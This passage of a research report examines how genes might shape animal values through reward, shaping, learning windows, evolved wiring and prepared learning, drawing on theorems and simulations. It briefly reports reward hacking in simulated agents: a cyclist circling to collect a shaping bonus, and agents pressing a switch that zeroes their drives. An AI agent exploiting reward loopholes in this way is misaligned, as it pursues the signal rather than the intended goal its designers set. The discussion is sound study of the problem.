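- Temporal γ-indifference: an earlier event multiplies the importance of any later difference by a factor between 0 and 1, which may vary with the event.

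The bun puzzle violates the last condition. Under that condition, a breakfast bun can make the child care less about lunch, but it can't turn a good lunch into a bad one.

Early attachment can break the condition in the same way. A child who spends infancy with caregiver A may later prefer A to B, while a child who spends it with B may later prefer B to A. Under the condition, early contact with either caregiver can only multiply the difference in value between a later hour with A and a later hour with B by a number between 0 and 1, so it can shrink or erase the preference but can't reverse it. A Markov reward that depends only on the current visit therefore can't rank A above B for one child and below B for the other.

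Bowling and colleagues also show what happens without the last condition. The other four are enough if the reward function may look at the whole past. The reward for a new event is then simply the amount it adds to the worth of the history so far:

r(event, given history) = u(history followed by event) − u(history)

Here u is the worth of a history. This is a wide reward function taken to its limit. It fits attachment easily, but Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that it may need a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent might not be able to keep.

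Some goals may be impossible to express as reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that bodily needs often act as limits rather than as quantities to maximise. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food at a 2% risk of death, staying home brings no food and no risk, and the animal will accept an average risk of up to 1%. Its best plan is to forage half the time. But under any single reward function, an equal mixture of two options is worth their average, so it can't be better than both. The animal's preference for the mixture therefore violates the independence condition. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that Markov rewards can't express most tasks with several separate objectives or with an aversion to risk. If animals have such goals, this is a problem for reward-based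 theories in general, but it does not especially support explanations based on attention or timing. Hamidi and Deacon also accept that a reward can handle needs that merely vary with context, as long as the state records the context.

All these theorems concern which behaviour is *best* under a given reward function. Abel and colleagues explicitly leave out how reward affects the course of learning. Attention and timing act on the course of learning, so they need a different kind of result.

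### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Engineers often use reward shaping, which adds extra reward to guide a learner towards behaviour it would otherwise find slowly or never. A badly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, illustrates the problem with an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the bonus on each lap.

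The safe kind of bonus works like a deposit. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the learner moves from s to s′, add

F = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where g is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell is that the same policies are optimal with this bonus as without it.

The reason is a cancellation. Over a lifetime that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

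[gΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + g[gΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + g²[gΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is −Φ(s₀). The leftover final term approaches zero because g is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. All policies start from the same s₀, so they all receive the same total and their ranking doesn't change.

An attention bias can have this form. Suppose looking at a face has a potential of 2 and looking elsewhere has a potential of 0, with g = 0.9. An infant who turns to a face gains 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Looking for another moment gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and turning away gives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Discounted to the start, the three steps add up to 1.8 − 0.18 − 1.62 = 0. The bias encourages the infant to look at the face, but the later losses cancel the initial gain.

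The case is different for an infant who simply enjoys faces and gets 1 unit of reward for every moment of looking. No later loss cancels that bonus, so it can change what is best for the infant to do, and a genetic change in its size would be a change in the narrow reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without the potential form, apart from a rescaling of all rewards, will change the optimal policies in at least some environments. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares potential-based shaping to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

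Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change with time, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). An infant's bias towards faces could therefore fade with age without changing the optimal policy. The same paper reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one, but that Behboudian and colleagues later showed the conversion can change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group instead shrinks the bonus during training so that, by the end, it no longer affects the optimal policy.

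### Shaping as a different starting point

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that each learn a value for every action in every situation. One receives the shaping bonus, while the other receives no bonus but starts with values that are higher than the first learner's by Φ(s) for every action available in situation s. Given the same experiences, the two always make identical updates.

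Suppose that, apart from any bonus, the infant in the last example gets no reward for turning to a face. The learner with the bonus starts with all values at 0, so its prediction error is the bonus, 1.8. The learner without the bonus starts with a value of 2 for everything it might do while looking at a face. The rule adds the reward to the discounted value of what comes next and subtracts the current value, so this learner's error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0, which is also 1.8. If both learners choose by comparing the values of their available actions, no observer could tell them apart by their behaviour.

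This supports reducing innate expectations to rewards, but the mathematics equally supports the reverse. A defender of the reward account can redescribe an innate expectation that faces are worth looking at as a reward for turning to them, and a critic can redescribe that reward as an innate expectation.

If an attention bias is equivalent to potential-based shaping, it changes the path and speed of learning but not which policies are best. A learner that keeps learning and keeps trying every option often enough will end up with a policy that is optimal for its original rewards. For such a learner, the defender is right that attention has no lasting effect of its own, except when several policies tie for best. Under the theorem, all of them remain optimal, but the bias may determine which one the learner adopts.

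Each of the assumptions can fail in a real animal. The equivalence requires identical experiences, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict. A difference in speed alone can also determine whether an animal learns at all. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of situations and acts to reach a goal even once, whereas high starting values keep that time polynomial in predictable environments. If one learner needs 2ⁿ steps and another needs n², then at n = 30 the first needs about a billion steps, too many for an animal to complete, while the second needs 900.

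### A caregiver and a closing window

The learning rule from the start of the report can show what happens when learning stops early. Suppose caregiver A visits an infant called Mira five times, each visit brings a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The learned value V(A) rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938 and 0.969. Mira has not met caregiver B, so V(B) is 0. Then the window closes and the learning rate for caregivers drops to zero.

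Later the rewards swap, so A brings 0 and B brings 1. A and B both visit regularly, and Mira has ample experience of each. The table compares her with a learner whose window never closes.

| Stage | Window closed: V(A) | Window closed: V(B) | Window open: V(A) | Window open: V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of infancy | 0.969 | 0 | 0.969 | 0 |
| One later visit from each | 0.969 | 0 | 0.484 | 0.5 |
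| Five later visits from each | 0.969 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.969 |

The open learner comes to prefer B after a single visit from each caregiver, but Mira will prefer A for the rest of her life. If the two differ only in a gene that sets the closing date, that gene has changed a lasting preference without changing the narrow reward function, so it meets the definition of a non-reward channel.

To copy Mira through a different reward function, a learner that never stops learning would need one that keeps favouring A in adulthood, when A brings nothing useful. Extra reward from A during infancy isn't enough, because at a learning rate of 0.5, ten later visits shrink any leftover advantage by a factor of about a thousand.

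It must also do the reverse for Noor, who had the same infancy as Mira except that her caregiver was B, and for whom the rewards have since swapped in A's favour. At some later moment the two women are the same age, equally hungry, and looking at the same two people, but Mira must find A more rewarding and Noor must find B more rewarding. They differ only in their histories, so a reward function based on their current senses and bodies would give both women the same rewards, even if it had a term for age. A permanently open learner can therefore copy both women only if its reward depends on whom it met early, which makes its reward function wide.

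In the narrow reward function, "bodily state" has to mean things like temperature and blood sugar. If it included synapses, the function could depend on anything an animal has ever learned, because every memory leaves a physical trace. This rules out the reply that the trace left by early contact is part of the body's present state.

The example shows only that a closing window can't always be rewritten as a narrow reward. Whether any real attachment works this way is a question for the rearing experiments on critical periods.

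### Two fruits and a first taste

Lasting differences can arise even if the period for learning never ends. Otto and Pia have the same reward function, under which plums are worth 6 and pears 10. Both have a learning rate of 0.5, start with learned values of 0 for both fruits, and always choose the fruit with the higher learned value. Otto tends to notice round, dark things, so he tastes a plum first. Pia notices the pears and tastes one of those first.

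Otto's first plum raises V(plum) to 3. V(pear) is still 0, so he keeps eating plums, and V(plum) rises to 4.5, then 5.25, and on towards 6. He never tastes a pear. Pia's value for pears rises towards 10 in the same way. If Otto's attention bias vanished the next morning, he would still choose plums.

Otto has had no bad experience, unlike the child who gave up on the bakery after a stale bun. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) describe both an early disappointment that stops an animal from sampling something again and an early habit that confirms itself. They add that reinforcement learning researchers often miss such differences between individuals because they report only the average or the best of many runs.

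However, Otto would lose his preference for plums if he tried the less valued fruit on one visit in ten. His first pear would bring V(pear) to 5, still below his value for plums. The second would bring it to 7.5, and he would switch to pears. This would take about twenty visits on average. He would also switch if he started with high expectations. If both values started at 12, his first plum would lower V(plum) to 9, he would turn to pears, and V(pear) would settle at 10. An attention bias therefore has a lasting effect only in combination with other settings, such as how much an animal explores and what it expects of things it hasn't tried, which genes may also influence.

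We could redescribe Otto's bias as a small reward for looking at plums that is later taken back. This wouldn't explain his lasting preference, because pears would still be the best choice under his rewards. He eats plums because he stopped looking before he found the pears. People can probably correct this kind of error easily with fruit, which they can taste hundreds of times. It may be harder to correct when choosing a career or a spouse, because they can try only a few.

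### What a rewrite loses

A reward function that reproduces an animal's behaviour in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogued the ways to change a reward function without changing the optimal policies in a particular environment. These include potential-based shaping and any change to the reward for events that never occur there. Two theories of an animal's rewards can therefore make the same predictions for every animal with a normal upbringing but different predictions when an experimenter alters the rearing.

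Rewriting can also make the description much longer. For example, the recipe that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does has to encode the agent's whole policy. If situations differ in 40 yes-or-no features and there are two possible acts, an arbitrary policy needs about 1.1 trillion one-bit entries, roughly 180 times the capacity of the human genome. Behaviour that follows a short rule needs far less, but then the genome might as well encode the rule itself. Abel and Ho remark that the literature on reward and preference has so far given little attention to description length, so there is no general theorem on how much longer a rewrite must be.

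Using a wide reward function for Mira saves no space. The function can be stated briefly as "Whoever visited most in infancy is rewarding," but to compute it, a brain would have to keep a record of early visitors and stop updating that record at a certain age, which puts a critical period inside the reward function.

A treatment that reopened Mira's learning about caregivers could still distinguish the two mechanisms. If that learning has closed, reopening it while A brings nothing and B brings 1 should move her preference to B within a few visits. If her brain instead computes a reward from a fixed record, ordinary learning is already running, and more of it would leave her preferring A. Altered rearing alone couldn't distinguish them, because both predict that she keeps preferring A after the swap.

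Defenders of the reward account can therefore do more than relabel other influences as reward. They can argue that if a bias has the potential form, learning continues, and the animal explores enough, the narrow reward function determines which lasting preferences are best, and attention mainly affects how soon the animal acquires them. Critics can reply that outside those conditions the same narrow reward function is compatible with opposite lasting preferences, and that genes could plausibly set when the learning period closes and how much the animal explores. Simulations can test this more directly than theorems can, by letting rewards, wiring and learning rules evolve and measuring what each contributes.

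## Simulated evolution of reward, wiring and learning rules

Most computer models of evolution and learning have two loops. In the outer loop, a program creates many agents with different inherited numbers, scores each one, and builds the next generation from the best. This score is called *fitness* and stands in for survival and reproduction. In the inner loop, each agent learns during its own life, and it can learn from a different signal, reward. A researcher can therefore let the reward function, the starting wiring or the learning settings evolve, and see how selection changes them.

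### Reward genes and action genes

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures living on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two networks. An evaluation network rated how good the creature's present situation was. It stayed fixed for life, so it worked as an innate reward function. An action network chose the creature's movements. It started with inherited weights, which learning then adjusted to raise the evaluation. Creatures that found enough food reproduced and the others died, so the simulation used no explicit fitness score.

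Learning and evolution together sustained populations better than either did alone. Ackley and Littman also tracked which genes selection held constant in a long-lived population. At first, selection mainly preserved the genes for judging plants to be good. Later it mainly preserved the genes for moving towards plants from birth, and the genes for judging them became freer to vary. This is a case of the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning lets animals acquire a useful behaviour and selection later makes it innate. The same behaviour depended on reward in one period and on wiring in another, so which route selection favours may depend on the period studied.

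Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into an exact problem. Their *optimal reward* is

r* = the r in R with the highest average F(h)

R is a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the same learner lives through a range of environments. The history of one such life is h, and its fitness is F(h).

The best reward function is often not fitness itself. In one simulated world, fitness was the number of moments when the agent was not hungry, but the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward functions also took thirst into account, although thirst did not directly affect fitness. In another experiment, boxes contained no food for the first half of each life. The best reward function still rewarded agents for opening boxes, so they had the skill by the time food appeared.

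The extra rewards compensate for a learner's short life and limited ability to plan. A learner with unlimited foresight and full knowledge of its world would not need them, and one with different starting weights or a different learning rate might have a different best reward. The framework is therefore a good explanation of why evolution might install rewards for things like curiosity. It can't show that reward matters more than other routes, because it varies only the reward and keeps the learner fixed.

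In 2008, Stefan Elfwing and colleagues evolved shaping rewards together with the learning rate, the discount factor and the readiness to explore, then transferred the results from simulation to a foraging robot. The shaping rewards were potential-based, so they could affect only the course of learning.

In 2020 Zeyu Zheng and colleagues used gradients instead of selection to find a reward function that served agents well over whole lifetimes. The reward could depend on everything that had happened to the agent so far. In one task, two objects swapped values partway through, and the learned reward made agents less committed to the object they had favoured as the swap approached. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) notes that these rewards also worked for other kinds of agent and after changes in how the environment behaved. But this is a reward function in a wide sense,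 because it includes memory and timing.

### Twelve numbers for a set of drives

Metoyer tested how much an innate reward can do when its description is very short. The agents lived in small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. They started with untrained networks and received a task reward only when they succeeded. They also inherited four drives: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Three numbers described each drive: its weight, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it returned.

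Every need started at 0.5, and the total drive was the sum of each weight times the square of its need. The reward was the amount by which an event reduced this total, much as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The best reward that the main search found had weights of 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406. The starting drive was therefore 0.25 × 2.558, or about 0.64, which was also the largest total reward these drives could give in one episode.

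Fitness was the average success rate during training on two tasks. The search covered 240 candidate rewards and trained 1,440 agents. Metoyer then tested the reward with the highest fitness on a task not used in the search. The table gives the average success rate, from 0 to 1, over 20 new agents of each kind.

| Reward in addition to the task reward | New task | Harder of the two training tasks |
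|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| Searched drives | 0.457 | 0.349 |
| Hand-made drives | 0.768 | 0.073 |

The searched drives transferred fairly well to the new task, though they did worse there than a hand-made reward with special terms for keys and for the one locked door. All 20 agents with the hand-made reward solved the task, compared with 4 of 20 with the searched drives. On the training task in the last column, where the hand-made reward had no such hints, it did much worse.

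Good drives were also easy to find. Half of the 240 candidates came from random draws, and the best of these did about as well on the training tasks as the best from an adaptive search. Metoyer suggests that only four yes-or-no choices mattered much, such as whether picking things up was rewarding. If so, one random draw in 16 would get all four right. This supports the claim that a compact innate reward can help a learner a lot, at least in a world this simple.

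The drives failed badly in another test, in which Metoyer added an action that set every need to zero without penalty, like a switch that turns off hunger without food. Pressing it on the first step gave an agent the full 0.64. Average success on a training task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no drives. The switch had not existed during the search, so selection could not have removed rewards that were vulnerable to it. An animal's drives may have similar weaknesses wherever its surroundings differ from those of its ancestors.

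### Rewards that change with age

A reward schedule sets how the weights on different rewards change over a lifetime. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) evolved such schedules for agents in two grid tasks. The agents could receive three bonuses on top of the task reward: one for changing their own position or load, one for visiting unfamiliar situations, and one for being close to the goal. The genome had 15 numbers, which set the weight of each bonus at five points in training.

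Four search algorithms each ran for 15 generations of 12 schedules. Each schedule was used to train one new agent, and the schedule's fitness was that agent's average task reward after training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents with each winning schedule, using different random seeds.

| Schedule | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved, CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
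| Evolved, xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Evolved, DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved, L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |

Even the largest gain on the first task, 0.076, is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. On the second task, two of the schedules left seven of their ten agents with no reward. The best fitness on that task also appeared in the initial random population, so later generations did not improve on it.

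All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the strongest bonus, but Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba draws a different order from research on child development: control over one's own actions, then novelty, then sensitivity to reward in adolescence. A hand-made schedule in that order scored zero on both tasks. Three equal, constant, untuned weights also scored zero, so the hand-made schedule may have failed because of the sizes of its weights rather than their order. A better control would be constant weights that were also evolved. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the weights over time from the effect of choosing a good mixture.

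A reward schedule designed by people provides somewhat better evidence that the timing of reward matters. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents only at the goal early in training, then added a bonus for getting closer to it. In robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks, these agents succeeded more often and learned from less experience than agents given either kind of reward throughout, or the two in reverse order. The bonus was potential-based, so the order of rewards changed how well the agents learned but not which behavior was best. Park and colleagues compare this with Edward Tolman's rats, which explored a maze without food and, once food appeared, outperformed rats that had found food there from the start.

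### Wiring through a small genome

Other models put the innate information into connections. The genomic bottleneck rules out listing them one by one, so each simulated genome encodes a short rule that generates them. In the model of Shuvaev and colleagues, the "genome" is a small network that takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it for every pair produces the starting weights of a much larger network.

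A genome of about 2,000 numbers generated a network of about 600,000 numbers for recognising handwritten digits. The network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a network with random initial values and 98% after full training. It still got 79% with 1,038-fold compression. A network for sorting colour photographs into ten classes scored 76% before training with 92-fold compression, and 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, compression of about 3,500-fold barely reduced performance in the first games.

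In the photograph task, innate wiring gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. Their learning curves matched those of random networks that had reached the same level through training. With enough training the gap would close, so the head start does not count as a lasting difference under the test for a non-reward channel.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained simulated cheetahs with a reward for forward speed. Cheetahs with random starting weights often learned to tumble along on their heads or slide on their backs, while those that started with compressed wiring learned to run normally. Both groups had the same reward function and the two styles often earned similar amounts, yet the difference remained after training. This fits the shaping theorem's exception for policies that tie for best. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the runners with compressed wiring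 adapted within several hundred episodes. Fully trained cheetahs without compression took much longer because they first had to unlearn their old way of moving.

A running style is not a value, though, and each group had only four training runs. The compressed wiring also came from networks that had already trained on the same reward, so reward helped produce the innate difference, even though it did not differ between the two groups afterwards.

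In 2023 Dániel Barabási and colleagues took a similar approach, but used rules for which types of neuron connect instead of a network that generates weights. They too adjusted the rules, which then determined the individual connections. Hamidi and colleagues applied the idea to memory tasks, such as reporting whether a run of recent digits contains an odd number of ones. Their networks consist of copies of one module, and a small generator sets the connections from each module to the next. With 80 neurons per module, training these connections directly requires 6,400 more adjustable numbers for every added module, one per connection, whereas the generator hardly grows. The generated networks solved tasks as difficult as those solved by directly trained networks, and at smaller sizes they tolerated random damage to their connections better.

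These models show that short rules can specify useful innate wiring, but not that natural selection would produce it. Shuvaev and colleagues and Hamidi and colleagues both used gradient descent, which calculates how to change each number in a model to reduce errors. In Shuvaev and colleagues' model, what the large network learns even flows back into the genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

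### Inherited weights that speed up learning

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved networks that inherited starting weights and then trained with gradient descent. Fitness was performance after training, but parents passed on their own starting weights, plus random noise. Selection could therefore favor the ability to learn, even though offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned.

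One task was to link items with their attributes, such as a canary with the ability to fly. Each generation had 100 networks, each trained for 100 rounds. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' errors at birth stayed level or grew, but the networks became much faster learners. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 rounds of training to reach a set standard, while one from the last generation needed 148.

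Ordinary networks learned to tell plants from animals before birds from fish, while late-generation networks learned to separate all levels at about the same time. In a pole-balancing task, evolved networks at birth kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of a maximum of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. Still, their choices of left or right resembled those of successful networks more than expected by chance. Midler and Pan Vazquez measured the gain in learning speed only on the item task.

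The experiment is good evidence that selection can act on readiness to learn while innate performance stays poor, an effect that testing only newborns would miss. It is weaker evidence about lasting values, because the fast and slow learners eventually performed equally well. A tenfold difference in speed would matter more to an animal with few chances to learn, like the child who gives up on a bakery after one stale bun.

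### When selection leaves learning unused

The closest thing to a contest between wiring and a learning rule comes from Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*. Their genome has 54 numbers, which describe how simulated chemicals spread, when cells divide and how nerve fibres grow. A single cell develops into a network under these rules. Two further numbers, η and λ, can add a learning rule that changes each connection w throughout life:

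change in w = η × (activity of one neuron) × (activity of the other) − λw

This rule, which does not depend on reward, strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together if η is positive and weakens it if η is negative.

Medvid and colleagues first grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested them at balancing a pole for up to 500 steps. Only 4.7% averaged at least 200 steps. Just 0.56% of random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the successful ones reached that average, so the growth process itself helped. Learning barely helped badly wired networks. Even with the best settings for each network, it added about 2 steps in the weakest group, compared with about 61 in a group that already averaged between 350 and 450.

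The genomes then evolved in 30 runs for each condition. In the most demanding task, networks had to swing a two-part pendulum upwards, and its lower part doubled in weight partway through each attempt. Populations with 54 genes and no learning reached a median fitness of 0.786. Populations that could also evolve the two learning genes reached 0.775 and took about three times as many generations to get to 0.75. The small difference in final fitness may be due to chance, but learning clearly didn't help. Yet in a separate sample of networks that could already do the task, 87–96% did better under the same change of weight when they had suitable learning settings.

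Medvid and colleagues connect this with a mathematical analysis by Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler, who found a sharp threshold between conditions that favour learning and those that favour a fixed response. The threshold depends on how uncertain the environment is, how hard the task is and how long the agent lives. As a simplified example of the effect of lifespan, suppose a fixed preference earns an animal 6 units of food a day, while a learner earns nothing for 20 days and 10 units a day afterwards. Over T days they earn 6T and 10(T − 20), so learning earns more only if the animal lives longer than 50 days. An animal that lives 40 days gets 240 units from the fixed preference and 200 from learning.

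Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, reports an apparently opposite result, in which selection weakened innate reflexes. Two simulated robots had to find a patch of food they could detect only by driving over it. Fitness was the share of time they spent on the patch. Some robots ran on a single network with 1,768 inherited numbers. Others had the same network plus hand-built reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles, and 17 more inherited numbers that helped determine when each part took control.

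Robots with only the network spent 59% of their time on the food, compared with 36% for robots with reflexes and evolved priorities. One problem was that the avoidance reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle just when both needed to be on the food. In all three runs, selection lowered the weight of obstacles on the avoidance reflex, from 0.9 to 0.79, 0.53 and 0.61. It also lowered the weight of hunger on exploration and reduced how much obstacles suppressed the network.

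Montes-Gonzalez calls the network "learned", but all its weights were inherited and none changed during a robot's life, so the result doesn't show that selection favoured learning over innate behaviour. Both kinds of control under selection were innate, and a person had designed one of them for a robot on its own. The shift in the reflex weights is also less striking than it sounds. Montes-Gonzalez reports that three of the 17 numbers moved in the same direction in all three runs, but we would expect about four to do so by random drift, since each would have a one-in-four chance.

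### Genomes of equal size

A fair comparison of these routes would give each the same amount of inherited information. None of the recent studies described here does this, and the genomes they use differ enormously in size.

| Study | Inherited numbers | What they set | What changed during life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | 12 | Reward | All network weights |
| Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba | 15 | Reward at different ages | All network weights |
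| Medvid and colleagues | 54 or 56 | Wiring, with or without a learning rule | Nothing, or connection strengths |
| Montes-Gonzalez | 1,768 or 1,785 | Wiring, with or without reflex priorities | Nothing |
| Shuvaev and colleagues, digits | About 2,000 | Starting weights | All network weights |

Medvid and colleagues come closest to comparing genomes of equal size, with 54 numbers in one group and 56 in the other. But both groups had evolving wiring and neither had an evolving reward, so the result can't be used to compare reward with wiring. The reward studies have the shortest genomes in the table, but this doesn't show that reward needs the least genetic information, because the tasks differ and the agents in those studies were also given a powerful learning algorithm that did not have to evolve.

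A better experiment would give each agent the same number of inherited numbers, say 50. One population would use them all for reward, another for a rule that generates starting wiring, and another for learning rates, attention and the ages at which learning ends. A fourth could divide them among these uses in any way. All would have the same basic learner, lifespan and environments, and some environments would change during an agent's life. After selection, the researchers would give agents equal experience of several options and see which they still preferred. Nearly all these studies measure success at a task, which can't show whether two agents value different things or only differ in skill.

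### From grid worlds to brains

Simulations are most useful for disproving claims that something can't happen. The simulated cheetahs refute the claim that learners with the same reward must end up behaving the same way. Likewise, a genome of 12 numbers helps an agent in an unfamiliar maze, which shows that an innate reward can be useful even when it takes few numbers to specify.

The amounts are much harder to carry over to real brains. A brain doesn't have four drives, and nobody knows how many steps in a grid world correspond to a childhood. The searches were also short. Fifteen generations, or even 4,000, with at most a few hundred agents in each, is very little compared with the history of any animal lineage. Selection didn't favor learning in the pendulum task, perhaps because it gave no advantage or because 200 generations were too few to find it. Medvid and colleagues say their experiment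 can't distinguish the two.

Chance also affects which behaviour evolves, so a single run can mislead researchers about what selection favours. Montes-Gonzalez ran the network-only robots three times, and the three pairs reached almost the same fitness in different ways. One pair signalled when on the food, another signalled almost all the time, and the third never signalled.

The most serious limit of these simulations is that the researcher decides in advance what can evolve. Metoyer's search could not have improved the wiring, and the compressed networks could not have changed what was rewarding. Only the oldest of these models, Ackley and Littman's, allowed selection to move a behaviour from an innate reward to innate wiring, and selection did so. In real animals, all the ways that genes shape values can evolve at once, which is one reason to study selection on live animals, such as flies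 bred under different patterns of cue and outcome.

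## Conditioning and selection experiments on prepared learning

Animals learn some things much more easily than others. A rat that falls ill after drinking sweet water will usually avoid sweet water afterwards, but it is much less likely to avoid a light that came on while it drank. This selectivity is called prepared learning, and genes might use it to influence what an animal avoids without changing how bad any outcome feels. Most learning theorists of the mid-twentieth century did not expect such selectivity. According to Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, their central assumption was that the principles of learning are universal, so any standard task, such as rats pressing levers, would reveal them.

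### Bright, noisy water

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats water flavoured with saccharin. Each lick also set off a light and a noise, so the rats met both the taste and the audiovisual cue by drinking. Some rats then became ill from a lithium injection or radiation, while others received a shock to the feet. After several rounds, the researchers tested the rats with each cue separately.

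| What followed drinking | Sweet taste alone | Light and noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, from lithium or radiation | Strong avoidance | Little or no avoidance |
| Shock to the feet | Little or no avoidance | Strong avoidance |

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Garcia's group then repeated the experiment with hungry rats and food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size but not of a certain taste, and illness did the reverse.

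In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman placed such results on a continuum of *preparedness*, measured by how much experience an animal needs before it learns. Prepared links, such as taste with illness, are at one end and can form after a single experience. Unprepared links take many repetitions. Contraprepared links, at the far end, hardly form even after extensive training. Seligman explained these differences by evolution, since animals that quickly linked tastes with illness were less likely to eat the same poison twice. But the continuum only ranks links by how easily they form, and several different mechanisms could produce the same ranking.

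### Noticeable cues, ready links and bad outcomes

A rat might quickly learn to avoid something because the cue is easy to notice, because the outcome is very bad, or because its brain readily links that cue with that outcome. Only the badness of the outcome belongs to the narrow reward function. A noticeable cue should speed up learning about every outcome, while a readiness to link the cue with one outcome should speed up learning only about that outcome.

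Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that makes it easier to separate these possibilities. It extends the simple learning rule from the start of the report:

change in V = αβ(λ − total V)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome. The cue's *salience*, α, measures how noticeable it is. β is the outcome's learning rate, and λ is the strongest link the outcome can support, which is higher for worse outcomes. "Total V" is the sum of V over all the cues present, so cues that occur together compete for the same λ.

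Suppose one cue has a salience (α) of 0.3 and another 0.1, β is 1, and the animal meets each cue on its own. After a cue has been paired with the outcome n times, its link to the outcome has reached 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of its final strength.

| Pairings | Salience 0.3 | Salience 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% |

Both links reach the same final strength, λ, so salience affects only how fast they are learned. A worse outcome raises λ for both links.

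The result is different if the two cues always occur together. Each pairing then adds three times as much to the strength of the more salient cue, and learning stops once the two strengths add up to λ. The more salient cue ends with 75% of λ and the other with 25%, and further experience with the pair doesn't change this. The weaker cue catches up only if the animal meets it alone, followed by the same outcome. An inherited difference in salience could therefore have a lasting effect in places where the cues rarely occur separately.

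Salience can't explain Garcia and Koelling's result, however. Taste would need a higher α than light and noise to explain why the rats learned more about it before illness, but a lower α to explain why they learned less about it before shock. Changing β or λ doesn't help, because each applies equally to every cue that comes before the same outcome. To fit the results, the rule needs a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome, such as 0.3 for taste with illness and 0.1 for taste with shock. Domjan points out that the results are symmetrical, so they are as much evidence of something special about sights, sounds and pain as about taste and illness, although people usually cite them for the latter.

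### One trial, and one-day-old rats

The original experiment had no control groups, and in 1976 Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested another explanation. Illness might temporarily make rats more sensitive to tastes, and shock might make them more sensitive to lights and noises. If so, the two groups would pay attention to different things after the first round of training.

Domjan and Van Miller found that shock made rats wary of unfamiliar lights and noises but not of tastes, and that illness did the opposite. But these effects were brief. The effect of shock was gone after five minutes, and the effect of illness after six hours.

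They then designed an experiment whose results these shifts could not explain. Each rat had only one training trial, in which its licks produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by lithium, shock or a harmless salt injection. The next day, the shocked rats received lithium and the rats given lithium were shocked, so both groups had now experienced both. On day six, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before shock, and the taste if it had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to link light with illness or taste with shock.

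This result is hard to describe as an effect on reward. All the trained rats had one illness and one shock, so a narrow reward function would have registered much the same events for each rat. The rats differed in which cue came before each event. A defender of the reward account can explain the result by adding a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome, but those learning rates are not part of reward.

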